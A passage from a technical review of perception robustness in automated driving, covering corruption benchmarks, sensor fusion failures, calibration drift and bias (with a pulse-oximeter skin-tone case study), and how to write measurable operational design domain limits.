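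KITTI-C and nuScenes-C (2023) extended the idea to three-dimensional detection for driving, with 27 kinds of corruption for camera and lidar data. Researchers still use both, for example in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026). But papers often average the scores over all severities, which hides the knee, the point where performance drops sharply. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025), for example, trains on clean KITTI data, tests in simulated rain, fog and strong sunlight, and averages the scores over all five severities. A detector that scores 80, 80, 80, 20 and 10 as severity increases has the same average as one that declines gradually, scoring 60, 57, 54, 51 and 48. Only the first has a clear boundary that a maker could write into an operational design domain.

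Newer benchmarks corrupt data from several sensors together. MSC-Bench applies 16 corruption types to nuScenes, a dataset recorded with six cameras and one lidar, and tests six detectors that combine the two sensor types. Its resilience score is a model's average score over three severities divided by its score on clean data. On average, CMT kept 67% of its clean score and BEVFusion kept 55%. Is-Fusion had the best clean score of the six but kept only 62% of it, so choosing a detector by clean score would not have picked the most resilient one. Snow lowered the scores of four other networks, which draw road maps from the same sensors, more than any other corruption did. Their mAP fell from 62–74 to 19–24.

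*Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) also damages camera and lidar data together, using snow, fog and motion blur at matching severity. The paper is right that this is more realistic, because a real snowstorm affects both sensors. Its claim that earlier work damaged only one sensor at a time overlooks MSC-Bench.

### Synthetic damage and real weather

A standard objection to all these benchmarks is that a model's score on simulated weather reveals little about its score in real weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this objection on networks that assign a class to every pixel. They scored models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images, first on images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the middle severity and then on ACDC, a set of real driving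 images in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

Across models, scores on the synthetic and real tests had a correlation of 0.76, which the researchers take as good evidence that synthetic tests can replace real ones for comparing models. The correlation was higher for snow, at 0.87, although the synthetic snow looks quite different from real snow to a person. But it was only 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between synthetic brightness and real night.

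The result for night is weak because the brightness corruption in ImageNet-C makes images lighter, which is roughly the opposite of darkness. The fog result is more worrying, because synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better, at 0.68, than synthetic fog did. This suggests that some of the overall agreement reflects the general quality of the models, since a good model tends to do well on most kinds of damaged images. A correlation also shows only whether the models rank similarly, so it can be perfect even if every model loses twice as much performance in real fog as in synthetic fog.

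Engineers need real images to measure the size of the loss. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five detectors on about 12,400 clear daytime images from the driving dataset BDD100K and tested them on ACDC without adaptation. The detectors included three versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors, and DETR, which uses the transformer architecture. The largest loss occurred at night, when mAP fell 62.9% from its clear-weather value. DETR kept the smallest share of its performance, an average of 69% over the four conditions. The YOLO models had the lowest calibration error.

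The researchers attribute the losses solely to the environment, but the design doesn't support that. BDD100K comes from American cities and ACDC from Switzerland, with a different camera, so part of the loss may come from unfamiliar streets and vehicles. Checking this would have required clear-weather images from the Swiss camera. Some of the samples are also very small. The researchers found buses the most sensitive class, but the fog images contain only 23 of them. Even if a detector found all 23, its true miss rate for buses in such fog could be as high as 12%, at the 95% confidence level.

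Synthetic data are therefore good enough for ranking candidate models and finding roughly where their performance starts to fall, except perhaps in fog and at night. Setting a limit in metres or lux for a particular car requires real measurements. Fog chambers are a useful compromise, because the droplets are real and the engineers control the conditions. The dataset in *Diffusion-Based Restoration* includes about 1,500 samples from such a chamber and about 12,000 others.

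### Removing one sensor from a fused model

Combining a camera with a lidar should protect a vehicle when one of them fails. Many current systems convert each sensor's data into features on a shared map of the ground seen from above. They then combine the two sets of features, and another network uses them to find objects. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) tested three such systems with one sensor completely missing. The results are given as mAP on nuScenes.

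| Data available | BEVFusion | UniBEV | SB-BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | 0.669 | 0.642 | 0.674 |
| Lidar only | 0.564 | 0.582 | 0.645 |
| Camera only | 0.011 | 0.350 | 0.200 |

BEVFusion keeps 84% of its performance without the cameras and less than 2% without the lidar. UniBEV reached 0.350 with cameras alone, which shows that the images still contained plenty of information, so most of BEVFusion's loss comes from the network. The network probably learned to rely too much on the stronger sensor during training. Lidar measures distance directly, so the layers that process the combined features can remove most of their error by using the lidar features and treating the images as a supplement. Training does not correct this reliance if both sensors work in every example.

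Tests on clean data don't reveal that a model relies too much on one sensor, and neither do tests that switch off the sensor it relies on less. In MSC-Bench, removing up to five of the six cameras had little effect on the detectors, while removing some of the lidar's beams greatly reduced their performance. A team that had tested only the loss of cameras would have concluded that fusion works. Relying on lidar helps in low sun, because the lidar keeps working. It becomes dangerous when the lidar's cover is pitted or dirty and the car appears to have six good cameras as backup.

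A damaged sensor can also do more harm than a missing one. Essl and colleagues report the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in properties such as position, size and speed. BEVFusion scored 0.536 with the cameras removed, but only 0.345 in the most severe setting of a condition labelled camera fog. Their own system scored 0.696 without any images and 0.357 in the same fog. On these numbers, the car would have done better to ignore its cameras, but the network was not instructed to do so and kept mixing the bad images into its map. The comparison is fair only if the fog was confined to the images, as the label implies. MSC-Bench, for example, adds fog to both sensors.

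### Detecting a stop sign in time

None of these scores indicates whether a car could have stopped. Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, built a test around that question. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. They calculated the stopping distance in metres as

s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

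where s is the speed in km/h, r is the reaction time in seconds and f is the friction of the road. With a reaction time of one second on dry asphalt, the result is about 26 metres, and the test used 25.55.

Five detectors, trained on the same general photographs, processed each image. The researchers averaged their probabilities for "stop sign", counting anything below 0.20 as zero. Passing required the average to reach 0.75 before the car came within the stopping distance, and not to fall below 0.75 after that. This threshold is strict, because four detectors at 0.9 and one at zero average only 0.72. The first set of 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. A second set of 1,056 added harsher weather and signs with altered colour, texture or stickers.

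Many scenarios in the first set passed. Of the weather conditions, fog and a low sun (including a sun below the horizon) had the largest effect. The paper doesn't give an overall pass rate and describes the failures through selected cases. With an ambulance partly hiding the sign on a clear day, the average reached 0.75 only at 13.5 metres. With an ambulance in the way on a rainy night, it reached 0.75 at about 12.5 metres. The weather made a difference of about a metre, so the ambulance seems to have caused most of the delay.

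The altered sign gives better evidence about fog. At the stopping distance, the average was about 0.40 in clear weather and about 0.02 in dense fog with a low sun. The case meant to show severe glare is less convincing. Its result there was also about 0.40, no worse than in clear weather with a high sun. It placed the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, which the researchers elsewhere treat as night.

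The test is also too lenient in rain. It uses the dry stopping distance throughout, but on wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25, the researchers' formula gives a stopping distance of 50.7 metres. A car that detects the sign at 12 metres would be even further past the point where it needed to brake.

Vassilev and colleagues then drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 10 mph, the average rose above 0.75 at 28 metres and stayed high until about 10 metres, where it suddenly fell from 0.85 to 0.15. It recovered at 7 metres, just before the car reached its stopping distance of 6 metres. A lost track begins with a drop like this, and braking software that reacted to it might have released the brakes.

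At 25 mph, the average stayed near zero from 39 metres down to the stopping distance of 19 metres, and passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres. Engineers often use disagreement between models as a measure of uncertainty, but that measure was very low while the system was missing the sign, because all five detectors gave nearly the same output. These single runs show that several models can silently miss a sign at once outside the simulator too, but they can't show that speed caused the difference. The simulator, CARLA, isn't photorealistic, simplifies weather and doesn't blur images at speed, so its distances are better for comparing conditions than for setting limits.

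### The Euro NCAP robustness layers

Consumer tests have started to include some of these variations. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, added "robustness layers" to its 2026 crash-avoidance tests. Some layers make perception harder, through darkness, glare, rain, fog, dirt or an unusual target. Others test the car's decisions, for example by slightly changing the other car's speed or direction. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, measured how the layers affect the sensors alone. Most of the team works for the testing company Applus+ IDIADA, and one member works for Euro NCAP.

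Researchers fitted a production-grade camera and a long-range radar to a saloon car, and robots drove it through car-to-car braking tests while satellite positioning recorded the true distances to within 2 cm. Both sensors output detected objects instead of raw data. For each output, the researchers took the detection nearest to the real target and discarded it if it was too far off. The detection rate at a given distance is the share of outputs in which that detection was kept.

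Darkness had by far the largest effect. At night, the camera detected the target less often and measured its distance and speed less accurately. Varying the target's heading lowered the camera's detection rate between 100 and 150 metres and increased its distance error at shorter distances. The radar's performance hardly changed in any layer, apart from a larger sideways error when the target's heading varied and some small distance errors.

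The rule for discarding detections is generous, because it rejects only those with an error above both 5 metres and 15% of the true distance. At 100 metres, a car that the camera places 14 metres too far away still counts as detected. The researchers rightly report position errors separately, since the detection rate alone would not show errors of this size.

Perez and colleagues conclude that makers can meet most of the new requirements by adjusting the control software, without more accurate sensors. But this conclusion doesn't cover rain, fog, dirt, ice or glare, which the study left out because Euro NCAP mostly evaluates such conditions with data from public roads instead of on a proving ground. The researchers expect these conditions to affect perception significantly. The crossing tests also limit the conclusion, because in most of them neither sensor detected the other car early enough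 for a comparison.

### What training on degraded data gains and costs

If a network fails in fog that still leaves usable contrast, the obvious remedy is to train it on foggy images. In *Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions*, Mehra, Riffard and colleagues (2026) took two detectors trained on general photographs and trained them further on 1,713 driving images from sunny, cloudy, rainy and snowy days. With an ordinary camera, the YOLO detector then found 74% of objects, up from 58%, while its precision fell only from 88% to 87%. The gain was mainly in bad weather, and the detectors found about as many objects as before on sunny and cloudy days.

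Pedestrians were the exception, with average precision falling from 0.37 to 0.29 for YOLO and from 0.40 to 0.35 for RF-DETR. The training images contained 7,531 cars but only 480 people, so the imbalance may matter more than the weather. The overall score still rose for both detectors, so a team that checked only that score would have missed the decline for pedestrians, the class where a decline does the most harm. Training a separate model for each kind of weather gave unstable results, perhaps because each model had too few images.

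The gains for lidar are smaller. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports tests with six kinds of corruption at the fourth of five severities. On KITTI, adapting two detectors to corrupted data raised average precision for cars in the corrupted scans from 61.0 to 64.4 for one detector and from 62.2 to 67.1 for the other. Only one of the 12 combinations of dataset, detector and class got worse, a pedestrian detector that scored about 4 out of 100 before adaptation.

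Essl and colleagues trained their fusion system on a mixture of complete data, lidar alone and cameras alone. As the table above shows, this greatly improved performance when a sensor was missing. In clean conditions, the system performed almost the same as BEVFusion, with a slightly higher mAP and a nuScenes score of 0.697 rather than 0.703. The benefit for corrupted data was modest. Averaged over five kinds of corruption, the system kept 76.8% of its clean score, compared with 74.9% for BEVFusion. A variant that gradually faded out one sensor during training kept only 73.1%. Training with missing sensors apparently does little to prepare a network for corrupted sensor data.

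Training cannot recover an object that the data no longer contain. If developers penalise a network for missing invisible pedestrians, it can lower the penalty only by guessing from the surroundings, for example by reporting people near crossings, which creates false detections elsewhere. Labels can accidentally encourage this. Mehra and colleagues took their images from RASMD, a dataset that pairs an ordinary image of each scene with a short-wave infrared one, and labelled every object visible in either image. Some of the objects that the ordinary-camera models were trained to detect may therefore have been invisible in their images.

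The infrared images also show when a different sensor can solve a problem that training can't. From about 100,000 pairs of images, the researchers selected 532 in which infrared clearly helped. Windscreen glare and water droplets on the glass were among the recurring causes. Because the pairs were chosen for this reason, their number doesn't show how often infrared would help on the road. Over the whole test set, the best model for the ordinary camera had an mAP of 0.44, against 0.37 for the best infrared model, so infrared would supplement the ordinary camera, not replace it.

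## Finding and correcting a sensor that is systematically wrong

A systematic bias is an error that keeps the same size and direction from reading to reading. For example, if a car-wash brush turns a camera by half a degree, its images stay sharp and well exposed, and the network detects the usual objects with its usual confidence but places them all slightly to one side. Such a bias is harder to notice than lost signal, which leaves traces such as flat patches, noise or missing points, but it is easier to repair because the data still contain the information.

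### Gain, offset and noise

A simple model of a biased sensor is

reading = gain × truth + offset + noise

A perfect sensor has a gain of one and an offset of zero. An offset adds the same amount to every reading, while a gain error grows with the true value. Engineers who know the sensor's gain and offset can subtract the offset and divide by the gain to recover the true value to within the noise. They can't do this for a saturated pixel, because its gain has fallen to zero.

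Finding a sensor's offset and gain requires readings of at least two known quantities. A radar that reads 51 metres for a target at 50 metres may have an offset of 1 metre or a gain of 1.02. For a target at 100 metres, the offset would give a reading of 101 metres and the gain error a reading of 102 metres.

The turned camera's offset is an angle, so the sideways error grows with distance. At 100 metres, a rotation of 0.5° makes an object appear 100 × tan(0.5°), or 0.87 metres, to the side, which is about a quarter of a 3.5-metre lane. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of the next lane has 0.85 metres between its side and the line, so the system would place it just over the line and might brake for it. At 20 metres, the shift is only 17 cm.

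Averaging doesn't remove a systematic error. Suppose the sideways position also has a random error of 0.5 metres, independent in each frame. Averaging 100 frames divides the random error by √100, to 0.05 metres, but leaves the systematic error of 0.87 metres unchanged. Tracking filters combine successive detections similarly, and they usually calculate uncertainty from the noise alone. After following a car at a steady 100 metres for 100 frames, the filter would give the car's position an uncertainty of about 0.05 metres, although the actual error would be about 0.87 metres.

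Tilt can be worse than a sideways turn because single-camera software estimates distance from where an object meets the road in the image, and tilt shifts that point. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, a car 50 metres away touches the road 1.72° below the horizon. A tilt of 0.5° can reduce this angle to 1.22°, which makes the estimated distance 1.5 / tan(1.22°), or about 70 metres.

### When the bias appears after training

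Sensors can turn in their mountings after a knock, a repair or years of vibration. Heat also bends brackets and housings. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of calibration drift caused by temperature in lidars and radars. Ageing can change a sensor's gain. For example, a lidar's laser diode loses power as it ages, so the same surface returns a weaker echo. Possenti and colleagues class calibration errors as faults in the strict sense of ISO 26262. They have released software that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded camera, lidar and radar data, each at four severities.

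Networks that combine lidar and camera data depend on calibration to match lidar points to pixels. A pedestrian half a metre wide spans 0.57° at 50 metres, so a 0.5° error in the angle between lidar and camera shifts her lidar points sideways by almost her full width, onto the background.

A small camera misalignment nevertheless has little measured effect on detection scores. *MambaFusion* (2026), a paper on a camera and lidar detector, rotated the cameras in the data but not the lidar. At 0.5°, which the paper calls a realistic amount of drift, the detector kept 96.7% of its performance on unaltered data, or 98.1% with a module that learns to realign the camera and lidar features. The module's advantage grew from 1.6 points on the nuScenes detection score with correct calibration to 6.5 points at 2°.

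These figures are less reassuring than they look, because cameras matter less than lidar for position. In *FlowCalib*, Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp (2026) gave four fusion detectors the same relative error in two ways, by turning the lidar 3° in one direction or the camera 3° in the other. Performance dropped significantly when the lidar was turned, but hardly at all when the camera was. A test that rotates only the cameras will therefore underestimate the harm from a lidar knocked out of alignment.

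The score also tolerates small position errors. To calculate average precision, nuScenes counts a detection as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the true centre, and it uses four such distances, from 0.5 to 4 metres. A lidar that has turned by 0.5° misplaces a car 50 metres away by 0.44 metres, so a detection that is otherwise exact still meets the strictest limit. That error can matter when a planner must decide which lane the car is in. Engineers should therefore plot the sideways error against the calibration error at several distances.

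### When the bias is already in the training data

A network learns to reproduce its labels. If every label equals the truth plus 0.5, the network with the lowest training error outputs the truth plus 0.5. Test labels from the same source contain the same bias, so the measured error is zero. In driving, this can happen when developers use a misaligned lidar on the recording car to label distances for a camera network.

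The pulse oximeter, a medical sensor, is a better-documented case. It shines red and infrared light through a fingertip to estimate oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. Manufacturers calibrate it by comparing the light signal with blood samples from volunteers. Melanin in the skin absorbs some of the light, so a calibration that fits people with light skin can be wrong for people with dark skin.

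*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service had given patients to use at home. The study compared 11,018 readings from 903 intensive-care patients with laboratory measurements of arterial blood. According to HealthDay's *Higher Peripheral Oxygen Saturation Measures Seen With Darker Skin Tone* (2026), the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on average for patients with darker skin.

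Even such a small bias matters, because doctors act on thresholds. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 92%, the device's noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and readings above 94% need no action. An unbiased device would give a falsely reassuring reading about 9% of the time, and one that reads 1.5 points too high would do so about 37% of the time. The study found differences of this kind. Depending on the device, 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements in patients with darker skin were above 94% when the true value was 92% or lower, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% in patients with lighter skin. False alarms became rarer with darker skin, as they would with any upward bias.

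Earlier evidence mostly agrees. In *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review, 17 of 18 retrospective studies found some inaccuracy related to ethnicity. Those studies used self-reported ethnicity, whereas Martin and colleagues measured skin tone with an instrument. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* found an average bias of 3.5 points in White patients and 4.3 in Black patients, so most of the bias was common to both groups.

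A fixed correction for darker skin would remove the average error in pulse oximeter readings but not their wider spread. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of US veterans' hospitals, found that readings in Black patients were less precise as well as more biased. The effect on patients' health is less certain than the measurement error. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a meta-analysis, found the evidence of poorer treatment suggestive but insufficient for firm conclusions.

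### What a model inherits from the oximeter

In sleep medicine, the bias can enter labels. A common rule for scoring sleep apnoea counts a breathing event only if it lowers the oxygen reading by 4%. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, identified breathing events from airflow and checked how many met this rule. UA.News' *Pulse oximetry may underestimate apnea severity in Black patients* reports that the proportion was 21% lower among Black than White participants in one group and 20% lower in another. At that rate, a patient with 18 countable events per hour would score about 14, below the usual threshold of 15 for moderate apnoea.

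A constant offset could not cause this, because it cancels when the rule subtracts one reading from another, but a low gain could. With a gain of 0.8, a true fall of 4.5 points appears as 3.6 and doesn't count. Martin and colleagues found that all five oximeters read too high at low saturation and too low at high saturation. A gain below one produces this pattern, although random error in the blood reference can also contribute to it. To explain the gap between groups, the gain would have to be lower on darker skin.

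A model trained on these severity scores would learn to undercount events in the same patients, and testing it on more of the same scores would not reveal the error. The Boston researchers exposed the problem by measuring the heart's response to each event, which doesn't use the oximeter. This measure showed no similar racial gap. Among Black participants in both groups, it was also associated with cardiovascular events or death, while the oxygen measures had no statistically significant association with those outcomes.

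There is little direct evidence of the effect on models. *Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values* describes models that estimate the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood from oximeter readings. The neural network's typical error was 88.7 in Black patients and 84.6 in White patients, a difference of about 5%, and four of the five methods did worse for Black patients. The comparison doesn't show that the oximeter caused the difference. Testing could at least reveal an error in these models because they had a reference from blood samples, which a model whose labels come from the oximeter would lack.

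### US guidance on pulse oximeters

The first reports of the problem are nearly 40 years old, as Lipnick and colleagues note in a commentary summarised in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended testing on people with a range of skin tones. A later search of FDA clearance summaries, described in Sleep Review, found at least one of 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour in only 25% of summaries since 2016, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. Some makers may have run the tests without mentioning them in the summary.

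In January 2025 the FDA published a new draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, which recommends how to test and label the devices. Healthcare Dive reports that the draft increases the recommended number of study participants, and that the FDA plans an online list of oximeters labelled as performing equally well across skin tones. The draft does not cover general wellness devices, which include many of the oximeters sold in pharmacies and online.

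The draft isn't final, and the final version won't be binding either. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed pulse oximeters only as "under construction". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising the guidance is a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027. The FDA aims to act on 80% of its drafts within three years of the end of the comment period and on all of them within five. Comments on this one closed in March 2025, so the agency could act as late as March 2030 and still meet the five-year target.

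Manufacturers have started to respond. Philips (2026) announced a redesigned sensor with an accuracy figure of 1.6%, which the company says varies by less than 0.5% between groups with light and dark skin. This figure is a root mean square, the square root of the squared bias plus the squared spread. It ignores the direction of the bias, so it doesn't establish that the bias is the same in both groups. A sensor that read one point too high on dark skin and one point too low on light skin, with a spread of 1.25 points in both, would score 1.6% in each group.

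### Calibration against a known target

The basic way to correct a misaligned vehicle sensor is to have it measure something whose position is known. At the factory, the car stands on a level floor in front of boards with a printed pattern. Software finds the pattern in the image or scan and calculates the rotation and shift that would explain where it appears. To correct gain, engineers can use grey panels of two known brightnesses for a camera, or panels of known reflectivity for a lidar.

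Factory calibration is only as accurate as the target it uses. If a target board 4 metres away stands 3.5 cm too far to the left, every car calibrated against it leaves the line with an error of 0.5°. Comparing the cars with one another won't reveal the error, since they all have the same one.

Factory calibration becomes outdated, so workshops need to repeat it after a collision or a new windscreen, and at regular intervals that depend on how fast the sensor drifts. If the system tolerates 0.2° of misalignment and the mounting moves by up to 0.1° a year, the longest safe interval is two years. But a knock the day after a check can go unnoticed until the next check, and a check in a cool workshop misses an error that appears only when the sensor is hot.

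### Calibration while driving

Online calibration estimates the error from ordinary traffic scenes. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method for stereo cameras, which measure distance from an object's sideways shift between two images. The software moves one image up or down by a few pixels, counts the points it can match with the other image at each position, and keeps the position with the most matches.

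This step corrects vertical misalignment, but a slight sideways turn of one camera still leaves plenty of matches while changing every measured distance. Suppose the cameras are 30 cm apart and have a focal length of 2,000 pixels. An object 50 metres away then shifts by 12 pixels between the images. Turning one camera by 0.05° can reduce that shift to about 10.3 pixels, making the object appear 58 metres away. The paper combines the vertical search with two other refinements.

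Other methods use a network to estimate the rotation and shift between different kinds of sensor. *RLCNet* (2025), which covers lidar, radar and cameras, reports average errors below 0.25° and 1.5 cm, and detection of drift as small as 0.08° and 1.6 cm from two consecutive frames. An error of 0.25° misplaces an object 100 metres away by 0.44 metres, so online calibration of this accuracy can correct a knocked sensor but may not match a good factory calibration.

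Tests of these methods also depend on an earlier calibration. *Online Target-less Radar-LiDAR-Camera Extrinsic Calibration via Joint Optimization* (2026) misaligned its data by up to 5° and 0.5 metres and checked whether the method recovered the original values. Those values came from target boards, so if the boards had been in the wrong place, the method would have scored best by reproducing the resulting error.

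An automatic correction can also make things worse. Tahiraj and colleagues point out that most methods learn to adjust the lidar to match the camera. If the camera has turned by 0.5° and the lidar is correct, the method applies the same 0.5° error to the lidar. The two sensors then agree, but both are wrong by 0.87 metres at a distance of 100 metres.

One precaution is to apply a correction only when the method's confidence in it is high enough, which requires that confidence to be reliable. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) tests this precaution on simulated drift. The paper reports a negative result for an extension to recursive odometry, where each estimate of the car's movement builds on the last.

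### Errors that sensors share

Comparing two sensors can reveal a bias only if their errors differ. If both measure the same quantity and have the right gain, then, leaving noise aside,

reading A − reading B = offset A − offset B

If a roof rack that carries both the camera and the lidar turns by 0.5°, both sensors are off by the same angle, and comparing them shows no difference. Tahiraj and colleagues likewise warn that objects can appear in the wrong lane even if the sensors are perfectly aligned with each other. All five oximeters read higher on darker skin, so a nurse who checked one against another could also have found them in agreement.

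When two sensors disagree, the difference doesn't show which one is wrong. A third sensor can settle it if its error is independent of the other two. A map can serve as the third because it records where lane lines and signs should be. But if the car uses the camera being checked to work out its position and heading on the map, the software can attribute the camera's misalignment to the car's heading, and the camera will still appear to match the map. Taking the heading from satellite positioning avoids this. A map built with misaligned sensors can also contain the same bias as the car's sensors.

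Tahiraj and colleagues use the car's movement as the reference for checking its lidar's alignment. When a car drives straight ahead, parked cars and posts should move straight backwards in its lidar data. If the lidar has turned, they appear to move at an angle. The method removes the ground and all moving objects from the scans, estimates how each remaining point moves, and passes the pattern to a network that classifies the lidar as aligned or misaligned. The method can detect a turned roof rack because it doesn't rely on a second sensor.

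In tests on nuScenes with artificial errors, the network detected 90% of misalignments between 2° and 5° and about 80% of those between 0.5° and 2°. When the error was in pitch alone, it detected only 23 of 93. The researchers suggest this is because pitch moves all points up or down uniformly, while a sideways turn affects points in front of the car differently from those beside it. They removed moving objects using the dataset's own labels, which a car on the road doesn't have. They also counted errors of up to 0.4° as aligned, though an error of that size shifts an object at 100 metres by 0.7 metres.

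False alarms are the larger obstacle to using the method in a fleet. The network wrongly flagged 187 of 714 aligned samples, or 26%. If ten cars in a thousand had a misaligned lidar, a single check would find about eight of them and wrongly flag about 260 others. Requiring several alarms in a row would help if the mistakes were random, but it would help less if certain streets or cars caused them repeatedly.

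## Writing an operational design domain that covers sensor limits

Even a well-calibrated sensor has limits that testing reveals. The maker turns those limits into conditions in the ODD that a road authority, a test engineer or the vehicle's own software can check. Whoever writes the ODD must choose which conditions to name, how to measure them, and how much margin to leave before detection fails.

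### The attribute classes

*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), known as PAS 1883, set out a hierarchy of conditions for British trials. The international standard that followed, ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles*, 2023), uses the same three top-level classes. BSI withdrew the 2020 text in March 2025. The current version, BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, is a guide to applying ISO 34503, with detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain in space and time.

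| Class | Main attributes in ISO 34503 | Examples that matter to sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones, drivable area, junctions, special, basic and temporary structures | Blurred lane markings, tall buildings or foliage that cause interference |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, particulates, illumination, connectivity | Rain, snow, fog, low light |
| Dynamic elements | Other traffic, the automated vehicle itself | Vehicles that hide pedestrians, the car's own speed |

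Most sensor limits belong under environmental conditions, but naming a class of conditions doesn't set a limit. FAME's *Particulates* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary based on PAS 1883, lists mist and fog, sand and dust, smoke and pollution, volcanic ash, and marine particulates in coastal areas, without giving a visibility in metres for any of them.

Under an ISO rule, an ODD that permits a broad attribute also permits all its predefined subattributes. An ODD that lists "fog" without a limit therefore permits every fog. If a system can handle only light rain, below 2.5 millimetres per hour, the ODD has to give that figure, because "rainfall" alone also covers a cloudburst.

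ISO 34503 requires an objective measurement for every attribute, but its scope excludes test procedures and monitoring requirements. Two manufacturers can both follow it and still measure fog in conflicting ways.

The standard also distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions where the vehicle will work, and the current operational domain, which is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. Suppose a shuttle's ODD ends at 2.5 millimetres of rain per hour, and the city exceeds that rate during 3% of service hours. In a 16-hour day, the shuttle will be outside its ODD for about half an hour on average. By comparing the ODD with the target operational domain before deployment, the operator can estimate how often the shuttle will need a fallback.

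### Lists of what is allowed and what is excluded

An ODD can list the permitted conditions and forbid everything else, or list the forbidden conditions and permit everything else. The choice matters most for conditions that nobody thought of. For example, an ODD that excludes only snow and fog allows a car to drive into smoke from a burning field, while one that permits only clear air, light rain and thin fog does not.

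For sensor limits, a list of permitted conditions is safer than a list of excluded ones, because anything the maker forgot to test stays outside the ODD. It can also rule out harmless conditions, such as dust too light to affect any sensor. In practice, ODDs mix the two kinds of list. ISO provides for inclusions, exclusions and conditional statements, and treats everything inside a named zone as part of the ODD unless the writer explicitly excludes it. If a maker names a whole city district, the ODD therefore includes the district's unlit underpass unless the maker excludes it.

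Computers can check an ODD only if it has a fixed format. ASAM (2025), an industry association for vehicle development and testing standards, released version 1.0.0 of such a format, OpenODD, in April 2025. OpenODD consists of a data model with taxonomies and modular rules for including or excluding conditions. Engineers can write the rules in YAML (a plain-text data format), in spreadsheets, or in ASAM's existing language for test scenarios, and translate the rules from one to another.

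One of ISO's examples is a conditional rule that permits 70 km/h when rainfall is zero and 40 km/h when it is above zero. Software can check the current rainfall and speed against this rule and give a definite answer. It can also sort test scenarios by whether they are inside the ODD, outside it or on its boundary. But a file that contains "fog: not heavy" can have perfect syntax and still leave the limit undefined. ASAM's requirements for the format include "measurable and verifiable", which only the writer can ensure.

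### From detection range to speed

A car must be able to stop within the distance at which it reliably detects an obstacle. At v metres per second, it covers v × t metres during a reaction time of t seconds, and another v² / 2a metres while braking at a metres per second squared. If the total equals the detection range R, the highest safe speed is

v = √(a²t² + 2aR) − at

With a reaction time of one second and braking of 5 m/s², a detection range of 150 metres allows a speed of about 34 m/s (123 km/h). A range of 60 metres allows 20 m/s (72 km/h), and 30 metres allows about 13 m/s (47 km/h). If a wet road reduces braking to 3 m/s², the safe speed for a 60-metre range falls to about 58 km/h. Rain can therefore lower the safe speed in two ways, by shortening the detection range and by lengthening the braking distance. The formula assumes a stationary obstacle, so an oncoming car requires more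 range.

Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri, in *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, start from the rules a feature has to meet. They derive the detection range those rules require, compare it with the range the sensors achieve in each condition, and exclude the conditions where the sensors fall short. Their example is a motorway lane-keeping system under UN Regulation No. 157, which requires a forward detection range of at least 150 metres at 130 km/h. The formula above gives about 167 metres for that speed. To stop within 150 metres, a car would have to brake at about 5.7 m/s² or react in about half a second.

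In a simulator, the researchers measured the maximum range at which the sensors detected another vehicle.

| Sensors | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 204.8 m | 135.0 m |
| Camera and lidar | 204.8 m | 193.4 m |

The camera alone falls short of 150 metres at night, so Eichenseer and colleagues state in the ODD that the system shall not operate at night at speeds up to 130 km/h, which rules out night driving altogether. Setting a lower maximum speed at night would exclude less. With a range of 135 metres, the formula allows about 115 km/h, as long as the car also meets the regulation's range requirement for that speed.

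A maximum range is also too optimistic a basis for a limit, because the system may miss most objects at that distance. The maker has to base the limit on a shorter distance, where misses are rare enough, and state what miss rate it accepts. To claim with 95% confidence that a system detects at least 99% of pedestrians at 60 metres, engineers need 299 independent trials without a miss.

### Making "no heavy fog" testable

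A limit such as "no heavy fog" can't be tested, because people can disagree about which fog is heavy. A testable limit needs a quantity, a threshold, a measuring method and a margin. The figures below are illustrative.

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Visibility in metres |
| Threshold | At least 100 metres, at speeds up to 70 km/h |
| Measuring method | The vehicle's own estimate, averaged over five seconds |
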